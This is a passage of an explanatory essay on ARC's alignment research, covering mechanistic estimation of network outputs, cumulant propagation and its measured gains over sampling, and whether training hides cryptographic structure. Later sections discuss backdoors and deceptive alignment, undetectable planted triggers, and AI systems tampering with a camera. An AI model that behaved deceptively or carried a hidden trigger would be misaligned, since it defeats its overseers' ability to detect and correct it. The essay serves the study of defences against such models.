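
The principle does not specify how to find the advice, so ARC also has a "train and explain" version. A training program turns a random seed into parameters, and an explaining program turns the same seed into advice, taking at most a constant factor longer than training. This matters for cryptography because the process that plants a secret has access to it. If a training program picks a 128-bit key and hides it in the parameters, the explaining program can read the key from the seed and put it in the advice.

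The estimator may use advice it cannot check. For example, a training program might try many random settings of θ and keep one whose average output is unusually high by chance. The explaining program can detect this but has no short proof of it, so the estimator must accept the claim unverified. If the advice had to be checkable, the estimator would need more time, by a factor of about the length of θ, which Neyman and colleagues doubt is feasible in practice.

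### Why ARC expects the principle to hold

Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 about 49% of the time, while a simple calculation that assumes independence gives 50%. Sampling can detect the difference with about 10,000 runs. With 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, the gap is too large to be chance, so something about the circuit must cause it.

One possible cause is that several gates share an input, as in the three-input circuit described earlier. Given this fact as advice, the estimator can correct its calculation without running the circuit. Another possible cause is that only the first ten input bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The advice then only needs to include the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, because the estimator can check the 1,024 cases itself.

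The second possibility also shows why ARC aims, in general, only to match sampling. If the estimator has time to compute just 512 of the 1,024 cases, it has to guess 50% for the rest. Its error is only somewhat smaller than that of 512 random samples, and no better method is available because the remaining outputs have no pattern to exploit.

Some at ARC hold a stronger view. In a footnote to *Returning to ARC*, Christiano conjectures that, for every problem, mechanistic estimates improve faster with extra computation than the best empirical method does. ARC's researchers acknowledge that such a conjecture would imply a lot, for example that one could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play, by reasoning from the rules and the strengths of their strategies.

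### What cryptography still threatens

In the generator example, P(C_y) was either 0 or about 2⁻¹²⁸, and no efficient estimator could tell which, but the new standard doesn't require it to. If the true probability is p, sampling with N runs has a mean squared error of about p/N, whereas an estimator that always returns 0 has a squared error of p². The constant guess has the smaller error whenever N is less than 1/p, so for p = 2⁻¹²⁸ it is more accurate than any feasible amount of sampling. Multiplying the payoff by 2¹²⁸ doesn't change this, because it increases both errors by the same factor.

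On this view, the problem arises with ordinary averages. Suppose one circuit outputs 1 half the time and another three quarters of the time, and someone obfuscates both. A few dozen samples would usually be enough to tell them apart. But a mechanistic estimator that can't recover the hidden structure, and isn't allowed to extrapolate from outputs, has no basis for giving them different estimates. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* accepts that analysing finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case if someone had obfuscated them, which is why ARC plans to record structure during training.

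Random weights avoid most of this difficulty because nobody has planted anything in them. By the counting argument used earlier for short seeds, fewer than one in a billion strings of any given length have a description at least 31 bits shorter than the string. A large circuit built around a 128-bit key has a description far shorter than its list of gates, so a random choice would almost never produce such a circuit. Neyman and colleagues hope that any structure that misleads an estimator would make the parameters compressible in this way. If so, a method that works on random parameters would also work on all incompressible ones.

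However, rare structure matters when the required error is small enough. If c is the code of a random program, every program, including the cryptographic ones, has some small chance of appearing. To keep matching sampling as ε shrinks towards zero, an estimator without advice must eventually get all of them right, presumably by searching for structure on its own. Neyman and colleagues call this claim "arguably bold". They also expect random recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly, to be much harder than ordinary layered ones because interesting structure is more likely to arise by chance.

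### Sampling without randomness

The principle would be trivial if its third condition meant only that the estimator can't use random numbers, because a pseudorandom generator could supply the inputs instead. Suppose G turns short seeds into n-bit strings. An estimator can run a circuit C on G's output for every possible seed and take the average. If G fools every circuit of C's size, this average must be close to P(C), since otherwise C would distinguish G's outputs from random strings.

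Trying every seed is practical only if the seeds are short, since a 30-bit seed already requires about a billion runs. Russell Impagliazzo and Avi Wigderson proved in 1997 that generators with short enough seeds exist if some problem solvable in exponential time requires circuits of exponential size. Unlike a cryptographic generator, theirs may take longer to run than the circuits it has to fool. Most complexity theorists believe the assumption, and it implies that a deterministic program can estimate P(C) to within 0.01 in polynomial time for every circuit C. The program may still be much slower than sampling, so it might not meet the principle's time limit.

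With advice, even this gap disappears, and the argument needs no unproven assumption. If the possible inputs are numbered from 0 to p − 1, where p is prime, an estimator can use the inputs b, a + b, 2a + b and so on, taking remainders on division by p, with a and b chosen at random from the same range. With p = 11, a = 3 and b = 5, the sequence begins 5, 8, 0, 3, 6. Any two of these inputs are independent over the random choice of a and b. The variance of an average depends only on pairs, so the mean squared error is the same as for ordinary sampling.

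Some choice of a and b has an error, averaged over contexts, no larger than that of the average choice, so we can put that choice in the advice. A similar construction works for n-bit strings. Storing one choice for each power of two in the sample size takes about 2n² bits, which is less than a typical network with layers of n neurons needs for its weights. The resulting estimator is deterministic and meets the principle's limits on time and error, so only the word "mechanistic" excludes it, even though it explains nothing about the network.

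ARC has no formal definition of that word. Its working rule, given in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. The rule applies to parts of the network as well as to the whole. The estimator may make random choices, as long as it doesn't treat the inputs it checked as representative.

Not extrapolating from samples can make an estimate more or less accurate. Suppose each positive integer up to 2³⁰ scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. If the scores of 1,000 random integers add up to 40, sampling estimates an average of 0.04, while a mechanistic estimator stays close to its default of 0. The mechanistic estimate is likely to be much better, because number theorists have proved that the true average tends to 0 as the range grows. If the scores had a strong hidden bias, the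 mechanistic estimate would be much worse until someone pointed out the bias.

Hilton says that ARC's researchers can confidently classify most methods as mechanistic or not, but can't yet state a definition for others to apply. Their own experiments include a borderline case. For certain activation functions, they evaluate a one-dimensional integral using 100 fixed points, and they concede that this arguably isn't mechanistic. The rule is provably exact for polynomials up to a certain degree, which makes it look deductive, but for other functions it relies on the function behaving as expected between those points.

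The general principle is hard to test without a definition, because critics can't be sure what would count as a counterexample. The lack of a definition matters less for particular algorithms, because checking whether an algorithm beats sampling doesn't require one.

### How cumulant propagation works

ARC began with random problems simpler than deep networks, such as estimating how often a random direction lies on the positive side of every plane in a large, randomly chosen set. The solution takes the planes one at a time and keeps a polynomial approximation to the set of directions on the positive side of all the planes so far. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* extends the approach to random logical formulas and to permanents of random matrices.

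*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, which ARC published in May 2026, contains the most complete result so far. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple neural network. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights and then applies an activation function to each result, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. The task is to estimate a particular network's average output from its weights when the inputs are independent standard normal variables.

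The algorithm tracks summary statistics called cumulants, without ever running an input through the network. Cumulants describe how random quantities vary alone and together. The first-order cumulant of A is its mean, and the second-order cumulant of A and B is their covariance. Suppose A and B are two neurons that are each either 0 or 1. Both are 1 with probability 0.4, both are 0 with probability 0.4, only A is 1 with probability 0.1, and only B is 1 with probability 0.1. Each has mean 0.5, so treating them as independent would give 0.25 for the average of AB. The true average is 0.4, and the difference of 0.15 is their covariance.

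Higher-order cumulants capture relations among variables that can't be seen by looking at two at a time. Let A and B be independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, and let C = AB. All three covariances are 0, as they would be if all three variables were independent. But ABC is always 1, so the third-order cumulant of A, B and C is also 1.

A normal distribution has no nonzero cumulants above the second order. In a wide random network, the input to each neuron is a sum of many weakly related terms, so it is close to normal, and its higher cumulants shrink as the network gets wider. The algorithm therefore tracks cumulants only up to some order K and treats most of the others as 0. It works as follows:

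1. Start with the inputs, which have mean 0, variance 1 and no other nonzero cumulants.
2. Pass the cumulants through the weight matrix W. This step introduces no new error. The vector of means μ becomes Wμ, the covariance matrix Σ becomes WΣWᵀ, and third-order cumulants use three copies of W.
3. Pass them through the activation function. The algorithm writes the function as a series of polynomials suited to a normal distribution, known as a Hermite expansion, and keeps only the leading terms of a formula for the new cumulants.
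4. Repeat for each layer, and return the estimated mean of the output.

The approximation in the third step can be close. For two neurons whose values before the ReLU are jointly normal with mean 0, variance 1 and covariance 0.2, the leading term multiplies the covariance by 1/4 to give 0.05, and the exact covariance after the ReLU is about 0.053. In a random network with n neurons per layer, covariances between different neurons are typically around 1/√n, so the neglected terms matter less as n grows.

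Variances don't shrink in this way. For a neuron with variance 1, the same leading term gives a variance of 0.25 after the ReLU, but the correct value is about 0.34, and widening the network doesn't reduce the error. The algorithm avoids this by calculating such single-neuron quantities separately. When K is odd, it also tracks one number from the next order up, such as the average variance when K = 1. When the researchers removed these two adjustments, the error no longer fell with width, and the algorithm did worse than sampling.

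Storing the cumulants takes a lot of memory, since 256 neurons have about 17 million third-order combinations. The researchers found a factorised form that gives the same answer but needs only on the order of n² numbers for third-order cumulants instead of n³, where n is the number of neurons. This makes the algorithm about n times faster when K is 3 or more.

### The theorem and the measured gains

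The paper proves two bounds for networks with a fixed number of layers and n neurons per layer. The basic algorithm achieves a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n²/ε², which matches sampling up to a constant factor. If ε² is at most of order 1/n², the factorised version takes time of order n/ε², a factor of n less.

Both bounds are averages over networks whose weights are independent normal variables with variance 2/n, and they hold in the limit of large n. The tolerance can't shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/n. The proofs also require polynomial activation functions, so they don't cover ReLU, although the researchers expect they can extend them.

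The experiments did use ReLU. The researchers tested networks with up to 256 neurons per layer and 2 to 12 hidden layers, with K from 1 to 4. They treated averages over about 17 billion samples per network as the true values and measured computation by counting arithmetic operations. At width 256, compared with sampling that used the same amount of computation, the factorised algorithms reduced the mean squared error by a factor of about 1,000 for two hidden layers and about 10 to 100 for four. Sampling at carefully spaced inputs improved on random sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10. Results for two other activation functions were similar.

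With eight hidden layers, the fourth-order version did worse than sampling. The researchers conjecture that, with L hidden layers, the error grows like (L/n)^K, so doubling the depth would multiply the third-order algorithm's error by about eight. Sampling's error doesn't increase with depth. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants could make the estimate worse.

The algorithms' advantage was also generally smaller in actual running time, though they still beat sampling for networks with two hidden layers. The researchers blame an inefficient implementation, which spent most of its time on a small share of the arithmetic, and expect more engineering to fix this.

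### Estimating rare events

ARC had already tried to estimate rare events in trained networks. In *Low Probability Estimation*, Jacob Hilton describes his work with Gabriel Wu on small language models with one, two or four layers. They drew each word or word fragment of the input independently from a simple distribution, then tried to estimate how often the model's top-ranked output would be a particular one, such as "tree".

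The researchers ran the models about a billion times to measure the true probabilities, which ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Each method had a computing budget of about 100,000 runs, so plain sampling would usually find no examples.

Their best method based on the model's internals split each vector in the final hidden layer into two parts and treated the parts as independent. It could then combine any first part with any second part, so 1,000 samples gave a million artificial cases. A sorting trick avoided checking each case individually. The method still started from samples and used only the last layer, so it was far from a full mechanistic estimate.

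Wu and Hilton compared the method based on internals with importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the event more common and then corrects for the change. If an input is 1,000 times as likely under the new distribution, it counts for a thousandth as much. The method based on internals did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling.

Hilton still expects methods that use a network's internals to outperform sampling eventually. But a trained model has a lot of structure to find, so ARC went back to networks with random weights.

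The results were better for rare events. In the 2026 paper on wide networks, the researchers replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of a rare event. They used networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, including the threshold layer, and gave the third-order algorithm about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples takes.

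With that many samples, plain sampling is worse than guessing 0 once the probability falls below about 1 in 5,700. The cumulant algorithm's relative error was still under 30% at a probability of about 2 in a million, and it remained the best method tested down to about 2 in 100 million. Below that, no method did much better than guessing 0.

The researchers also estimated the first three cumulants of the final layer's inputs by sampling, then used the same formula for the last step. This did better than plain sampling and a simple normal approximation, but worse than full cumulant propagation. The third-order cumulants therefore help with rare events, and propagating them through the network gives more accurate values than sampling.

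This is good evidence that an estimator can reach further into the tail of a distribution than sampling can. But the events were rare only because they required an unusually large value at the end of an unstructured network, not because someone had hidden a trigger in the weights. Their probabilities were also far larger than 2⁻¹²⁸, the scale at which the cryptographic argument applies.

### Deeper networks

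Depth quickly became the main obstacle. In 2026 ARC said that its algorithms "break down as the depth grows" and launched a public contest with the platform AIcrowd to improve on them. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic. The contest started with networks with 8 hidden layers of 256 neurons, and its first full phase used a depth of 32.

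*A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), an unofficial summary that a participant prepared with a language model's help, suggests that ARC's approach worked poorly at that depth. One team found that the gain from ARC's third-order method fell from a factor of 46 at depth 4 to 1.3 at depth 32, where the method was also unstable. The fourth-order version ran out of memory. A simpler method that tracked only means and variances had about 40 times the error of plain sampling.

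The best published entries used improved forms of sampling. Some teams ran the network on a fixed set of 66,048 directions, chosen so that averages over them are exact for low-degree polynomials. Like the deterministic samplers described above, this method uses no random numbers but still evaluates the network at selected points and extrapolates to the rest. Other teams roughly calculated each neuron's mean and variance to find the neurons whose output was uncertain, and concentrated their samples on those.

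These results don't settle which method is best. The top leaderboard entries had errors roughly 100 times smaller than those of the best published entry, and none of the teams behind them had explained their approach when the summary appeared. In the next phase, at least one team went back to basing its estimator on third-order cumulants. The published results do show that an advantage proved for very wide networks can disappear at a realistic width when the network is deep.

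### Trained weights and real data

ARC doesn't know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling on random networks as the number of layers grows without limit, or on narrow random networks of fixed width as the required error tends to zero. In both cases, the errors that the current proof neglects no longer become small.

Training creates a different difficulty. It selects weights that work together, so cumulants that would be negligible in a random network may be the largest ones. In 2025, Neyman and colleagues reported substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the second layer of weights. Their method receives advice, tables of polynomial coefficients that summarize the trained function, and computes the average output as an infinite sum over combinations of those tables. They could approximate the sum by brute force when the hidden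 layer was enormous compared with the input, but they had no efficient method for moderate widths.

In a small experiment in the 2026 paper, the researchers used mechanistic estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, repeatedly adjusting its weights to lower the estimated error. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on samples. They suggest that the estimates may become less reliable as the weights stop being random. The estimates also have a consistent bias, which can build up over many steps, whereas random sampling errors tend to cancel.

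For larger trained networks, the researchers propose separating the weights into a structured part, which training selected, and a remainder that they can still treat as random. Nobody has shown how to do this in general. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial example of turning structure into advice. ARC says that designing good methods for trained networks is challenging "even for tiny models", and AIcrowd's page for the contest calls the goal "remarkably hard".

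Real input data poses a further problem. Nobody can write down the distribution of questions that people ask a chatbot, so developers can only collect examples. ARC considers it acceptable to learn about the data by sampling because the data hasn't been optimised to deceive anyone, while training may have optimised the model to look good. For instance, if the inputs follow a normal distribution with an unknown mean, an estimator can infer the mean from examples and then calculate the model's average output mechanistically. This can be more accurate than running the model on the same examples. Beyond simple cases like this, ARC had spent very little time on the problem by 2026.

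In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano lists trained models and real-world data among the remaining goals. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious aims before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He also thinks the bet is specific enough that, if it is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

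## Whether trained networks contain cryptographically hidden structure

In the cryptographic examples so far, a designer chose a secret and then built a program around it. Ordinary training has no such designer. It starts from random weights and uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the network's error on examples. Developers can record every step. If a network acquires its structure gradually, a second search that runs alongside training might find an explanation for each piece as it appears.

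### Searching for an explanation during training

Christiano made this argument in ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (2022). He considered finding explanations the main technical risk in ARC's plan, ahead of defining what an explanation is or checking whether it covers a new case. The language model GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and an explanation of why the words "happy" and "smile" are correlated in its output might need no more than that. An explanation of that size would be too long for a person to read, but a computer could search for it.

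If developers found networks by random guessing, they could find an explanation as long as the network by random guessing in about the same time. Real training improves a network in small steps, so the argument has to hold at each step. Given a good explanation of the network after one step, the change needed to explain the network after the next step should be no larger than the change to the network.

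For example, suppose each training step tries about a million (2²⁰) small changes to the weights and keeps the best, and the explanation can be updated to match by trying a million small changes to it. After 1,000 steps, each search has tried about a billion changes. Someone who starts from the finished network and guesses whole explanations of 20,000 bits has 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰ candidates. But a single hard step can make the step-by-step search infeasible too. If one update to the explanation takes 100 bits to specify, and getting only some of them right brings no visible improvement, that step alone could take 2¹⁰⁰ tries.

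Explanations can also be much larger than the rules they explain. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off by rules that take perhaps 200 bits to write down, but a correlation between distant cells might exist only because of one particular pattern of 250 cells. The post's answer uses gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid. Gliders can cause a large correlation only if they often emerge from random starting grids, so a search that uses as much computation as the simulation should find them too.

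Christiano therefore conjectured that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding the model and running it. In 2022 ARC had neither a clear counterexample nor a strong argument that this holds in the worst case. *Returning to ARC* adds some support from history. Mathematicians have discovered thousands of surprising phenomena by hand and reliably explained them by hand, so gradient descent might be able to explain what it finds. But this record is weak evidence about how much computation an explanation takes, because some explanations took centuries longer to find than the phenomena did.

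### Prime numbers and their impostors

ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, also from 2022, is about one such delay. The post's question is whether an efficient program can always distinguish two different reasons for the same output. Its hardest example is a test for prime numbers based on Fermat's little theorem, stated in 1640.

To test whether a number n is prime, we pick a smaller number a, compute aⁿ, and check whether the remainder on division by n is a. Every prime passes. Most composite numbers fail for some choice of a. For example, 341 = 11 × 31 passes with a = 2, but with a = 3 the remainder is 168. However, some composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. Gordon College's *Primes — Probably* gives 561 = 3 × 11 × 17 as an example.

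Primes and Carmichael numbers pass for different reasons. A number n passes for every a exactly when no prime appears twice in its factorization and p − 1 divides n − 1 for each prime factor p. If n is prime, the condition holds because its only prime factor is n itself. The condition holds for 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, because 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560.

There are 1,229 primes below 10,000 and only seven Carmichael numbers, so anyone who tries the test on random numbers will conclude that it detects primes. This conclusion can mislead someone who searches for a number that passes and also has some other property. If they want a multiple of 7 larger than 7, no prime qualifies, so the search can only return a Carmichael number, the smallest being 1,729 = 7 × 13 × 19.

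Christiano compares this to the earlier example of a camera that shows a smiling person, where a real person corresponds to a prime and tampering to a Carmichael number. If an AI system predicts the image in the same way in both cases, a search for actions that produce the image may select tampering even though nothing in the system represents the difference.

Better tests, such as the Miller–Rabin test, can separate primes from Carmichael numbers. Miller–Rabin uses the fact that if n is prime, 1 and n − 1 are the only numbers below n whose squares leave a remainder of 1 when divided by n. For n = 561 and a = 2, both 2⁵⁶⁰ and 2²⁸⁰ leave a remainder of 1, but 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67. Since 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1, 67 is a third such number, so 561 can't be prime. This also gives a factor of 561, because 66 and 561 are both divisible by 33. According to Stanford's *Primality Tests*, a composite number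 passes one run with a random a at most a quarter of the time. Ten runs therefore reduce the chance that a composite number passes to less than one in a million.

The difference between primes and Carmichael numbers is therefore not cryptographically hidden. It is harder to say whether an automatic search could have found the better test from the Fermat test alone. Christiano hoped for a short instruction to randomise specified parts of the Fermat test. If such an instruction took fewer parameters than the Fermat test, a parallel search could plausibly find it. But the instruction would have to yield a fact about primality that mathematicians learned only in the 1970s, without using any facts about numbers.

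In 2022 Christiano knew of no two clearly distinct mechanisms that an efficient test could not tell apart. This did not reassure him much, because nobody had defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely enough for others to look for counterexamples. He gave about a 20% chance that some formal version of the claim that such a test always exists is both true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering.

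The example also shows that a complete record of training may not be enough. If gradient descent learned the Fermat test, the record would show how each weight got its value, but it would not contain the Miller–Rabin test, because no training step used it.

### Deciding what to explain

A researcher who left ARC in January 2025 published a series of objections on the LessWrong forum, most of which do not depend on cryptography. The researcher worried most about facts that a network learns from data and that nothing else in the network explains. For example, OpenAI's language model GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama". A full explanation would involve the 2008 election and everything that led up to it, and none of that is in the weights. Anyone explaining GPT-2 has to accept the association as an unexplained empirical regularity in the training data.

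The difficulty is deciding which facts an explanation may leave unexplained. If it may also accept as a brute fact that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to, it is useless for safety, because deception could be the reason for the good behaviour and the explanation would leave that out.

The critic also questioned how a search with limited computation would allocate it. ARC planned to use some percentage of the training computation for explanations. Suppose a model encodes the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not the connection between them. An explanation that derives both from gravity would be better by most measures. A search that rewards such connections might use all its computation rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the parts of the model that matter for safety.

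ARC answered at the time that an explanation only has to capture as much as the model "knows". The critic never understood how to make this precise. One of ARC's test cases was a small network that finds the position of the second-largest number in a list, and it is hard to say what such a network "knows".

Some causes lie outside the model. A model that uses a Python interpreter succeeds partly because the interpreter works, and one that searches the web depends on what other people have written. We often explain such things by someone's goals. For example, a shop has food on its shelves because competent staff want it there. But if we explain a camera image of a safe diamond by saying that a competent AI system wants the camera to show one, we cannot tell whether the system guarded the diamond or tampered with the camera.

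The search for explanations also has to begin before anyone knows which behaviours will matter, because training starts with a long phase in which the model only predicts text. If a developer has kept only the finished model from that phase, ARC might have to ask the developer to train a new one from the start.

The critic gave the full plan roughly a 0% chance of working, whereas people at ARC usually said 10–20%. One commenter replied that ordinary training already solves a similar allocation problem, since gradient descent finds a workable division between facts to memorise and facts to derive from a general rule without anyone specifying it. The critic was unconvinced because training only has to find a division that helps performance, while ARC's search has to explain deception even when doing so doesn't help predict how well the model performs.

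### How ARC's position changed

In 2025 an ARC researcher replied that the work was best justified by a more limited goal, a theory of heuristic arguments good enough to apply convincingly to neural networks. The researcher at first hoped to postpone the problem of empirical regularities, but conceded after further discussion that no realistic application to alignment could avoid it, because any model that raises serious alignment concerns learns from real data.

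ARC gave a bolder reply in 2026, when it stopped accepting any purely computational fact without an explanation. It had previously expected to accept some, such as that a queen in chess is worth about nine pawns. Now it wants a mechanistic estimator to predict, more accurately than playing out games would, how much losing the queen reduces a chess program's chance of beating a particular opponent. It still accepts empirical regularities, but only as facts about data from an unknown source.

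ARC also says it no longer needs to choose which details of a network to explain. As in the matching sampling principle, a single explanation of roughly the network's size should cover everything training built into it. The estimator would handle the endless unstructured details by computing for longer. A specific question that takes n bits to state may require up to n more bits of advice.

ARC prefers the simplest facts about data from which the network's behaviour follows. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, and a tiny share of the network's parameters can represent it. The fact that this particular model always behaves well when asked is about as complicated as the model itself, so a learning method that favours simple facts should look for a smaller set of facts and derive the good behaviour from them.

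The reply concedes that the allocation problem returns when ARC has to decide which facts about the data to learn. ARC wants to learn the same facts as the model by training on a similar prediction task. The reply also acknowledges that the new position moves much of the difficulty to the earlier steps of ARC's plan. If ARC can't explain a network in a purely computational setting, it can no longer say that the unexplained part was an empirical regularity.

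This makes cryptography a bigger threat to the plan. An estimator that could accept some computational facts without explanation could also have accepted hidden structure that way. Under the new rule, ARC's claim fails if training produces even one important structure whose explanation no feasible search can find.

### When a defender can detect a hidden trigger

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a precise version of this problem. A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on inputs containing a secret trigger. The paper uses backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and badly once it finds signs that training is over.

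The analysis uses a game between an attacker and a defender, with functions that return 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some class of functions.
2. Someone draws the trigger x* at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the same class. It has to differ from f on x*, but it may differ on at most a share ε of all inputs.
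4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input, or f* with the trigger. The defender sees the function's full description and has to say which case it is.

A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if the defender has a strategy that wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. A defender who guesses wins half the time. The trigger must be random, because an attacker who could choose it could swap the roles of two similar functions, and the defender could not tell which was the original.

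The defender receives an input because inspecting the model alone can fail to find a backdoor. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that, under cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection of the model will reveal. Checking each input as it arrives could still catch the ones that trigger the backdoor.

**With unlimited computing power**, the answer depends on the VC dimension of the class. This is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. For example, take the functions that return 1 for every number above some cutoff and 0 otherwise. They can give either answer on any single number, but they can never return 1 on a number and 0 on a larger one, so their VC dimension is 1. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable confidence is

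max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC × ε)),

where Θ stands for a constant factor. The defender wins almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/VC.

In the winning strategy, the defender trains a new function on examples of the given function's outputs, repeats this many times, and takes a majority vote of the trained functions on the input in question. If the vote disagrees with the given function, the defender reports a trigger. Suppose the VC dimension is 100 and ε is one in a million. Each round uses about 200,000 examples and has at most about a 20% chance of including one on which f and f* differ. With enough rounds, the paper's bound on the defender's chance of losing is about 0.15%.

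With limited computing power, that strategy is too slow, but an efficient learning algorithm can replace it. A class is efficiently learnable if some efficient algorithm can, with high probability, closely approximate any function in the class from random examples, whatever the distribution of inputs. The paper proves that every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable if ε is small enough.

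For general circuits of polynomial size, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, an attacker can ensure that no efficient defender does noticeably better than a coin toss, even though f and f* differ only on the trigger. Neural networks can express essentially the same functions as circuits, so under these assumptions no efficient defence can work for every network.

Learning isn't the only way to defend a class. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input and gives its answer at a leaf. If the inputs are uniformly random bit strings, the defender can count the tests and report a trigger if the number is unusually large. For example, in a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one in 1,000 random inputs reach a leaf 20 or more tests deep. Two trees that differ on the trigger also differ on every other input that reaches the same pair of leaves. If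 they differ on at most one input in 2⁴⁰, at least one of the two leaves must be 20 or more tests deep. The trigger was random when the attacker chose f, so it rarely reaches a deep leaf in f, and the deep leaf is almost always in f*.

Christiano and colleagues call this defence mechanistic because it examines how the tree reached its answer and never runs the tree on other inputs. They have few other examples of mechanistic defences. Thomas Read found an obstacle to the obvious extension of looking for unusual inputs to the gates of a logical formula. In his example, two formulas differ on a single input, yet on random inputs each gate of the altered formula receives every possible combination of input values at least an eighth of the time. Rewriting the formula exposes the rare condition, so a defence might have to find the right way to rewrite it. It remains open whether an efficient defence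 exists for shallow circuits, whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length.

### What the theorems imply for ordinary training

The positive results assume that f and f* rarely differ, and ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* argues that this is realistic. If a deceptive model often differed from a well-behaved one during training, training would remove the deception. ARC doubts that the voting defence would carry over to deceptive alignment. That defence works because fresh training runs are unlikely to encounter a randomly chosen trigger, but a deceptive model would choose when to misbehave by its own reasoning, and training a fresh model could reproduce the deception.

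The negative result does not directly apply to trained networks either. ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as the construction in the proof. It considers it much more plausible that trained networks are obfuscated in an informal sense, and points out that researchers still can't understand most of what happens inside them. That lack of understanding is weak evidence of cryptographic hiding, because an algorithm may still be able to easily analyse something people can't read.

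The proof also depends on a secret key, which would let a defender easily recognise the trigger. ARC hopes that a record of training could help a defender in the same way, which is also the idea behind the "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle. No theorem yet shows that such a record is enough. ARC has suggested studying a version of the game in which the defender sees all of the attacker's computation.

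### What gradient descent can learn from examples

Another reason for optimism is that gradient descent is bad at learning functions that cryptographers would consider well hidden. The standard example is parity. Someone secretly selects some of the n bits of an input, and the correct answer is 1 if an odd number of the selected bits are 1. There are 2ⁿ possible selections.

Training uses the gradient to adjust each weight. With squared error, the gradient depends on the secret only through the average product of the correct answer (+1 or −1) and the network's sensitivity to that weight. Different parities are uncorrelated, so the squares of these averages over all 2ⁿ possible secrets sum to the mean squared sensitivity. For a typical secret, the part of the gradient that depends on the secret is therefore only about 2^(−n/2) times the typical sensitivity.

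For n = 100, the signal is about 10⁻¹⁵, and detecting it by averaging over random examples would take roughly 2¹⁰⁰ of them. If the secret involves only three of the 100 bits, there are just 161,700 possible selections, and the signal is large enough to detect with a feasible number of examples.

This is a weakness of gradient descent, not of learning in general. Each example gives one linear equation about the secret. If the answers contain no errors, Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving such equations, finds the secret from slightly more than 100 examples. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon proved in 2020 that gradient descent can imitate any efficient learning algorithm if someone designs the starting weights for that purpose and updates them on one example at a time. The limit therefore applies to ordinary starting weights and noisy averages, and someone could deliberately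 get around it.

Gradient descent on a network of feasible size can't learn a pseudorandom function from examples, whatever the starting weights. Suppose an efficient learner sees examples of such a function with a secret key and then predicts an output bit on a new input correctly 51% of the time. No learner can do better than 50% on a truly random table, so this learner would efficiently distinguish the function from a random one, which is impossible by definition. Gradient descent on such a network is an efficient algorithm, so the same limit applies to it. Christiano and colleagues cite a result that even shallow circuits, of logarithmic depth, are not efficiently learnable if a problem related to taking cube roots in modular arithmetic is hard.

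Experiments show that networks can learn weaker forms of scrambling. In 2019 Aron Gohr trained networks to distinguish the output of the cipher Speck from random data. They succeeded on versions with up to 8 rounds of scrambling, but the full version he studied has 22. In 2025 Tao Tao, Darshil Doshi and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences from a simple random-number generator. The generator multiplies, adds and takes the remainder after dividing by a number called the modulus. The networks learned to predict sequences from generators whose settings they had never seen. When the modulus was fixed, they did this by using its factors and the separate digits of each number.

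Tao and Maissam Barkeshli followed this with experiments on generators that also shift, rotate and discard bits. Their networks predicted new sequences for moduli up to 2²², even when each step revealed only one bit. The number of terms a network needed to predict well grew roughly with the square root of the modulus. If that trend continued to a modulus of 2¹²⁸, a network would need about 2⁶⁴ terms. The experiments show that output can look random to a person and still have structure that gradient descent finds. They don't contradict the theoretical limits, because none of these generators is designed for cryptographic security.

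Other experiments bear on whether an explanation could keep up with training. Boaz Barak and colleagues reported in 2022 that when networks learn parities of a few bits, their error stays near chance for a long time and then drops suddenly, even though the weights move steadily towards the solution throughout. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found something similar in a small transformer that learned to add numbers modulo 113. It first memorised its training examples and later began to generalise abruptly, but it had been building a method based on sines and cosines long before it generalised.

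The stepwise argument requires gradual progress of this kind. But Nanda and colleagues could measure it only after studying the trained network to work out its method. They did not show that an automatic search could have recognised the method while it was forming.

### Learned structure and written structure

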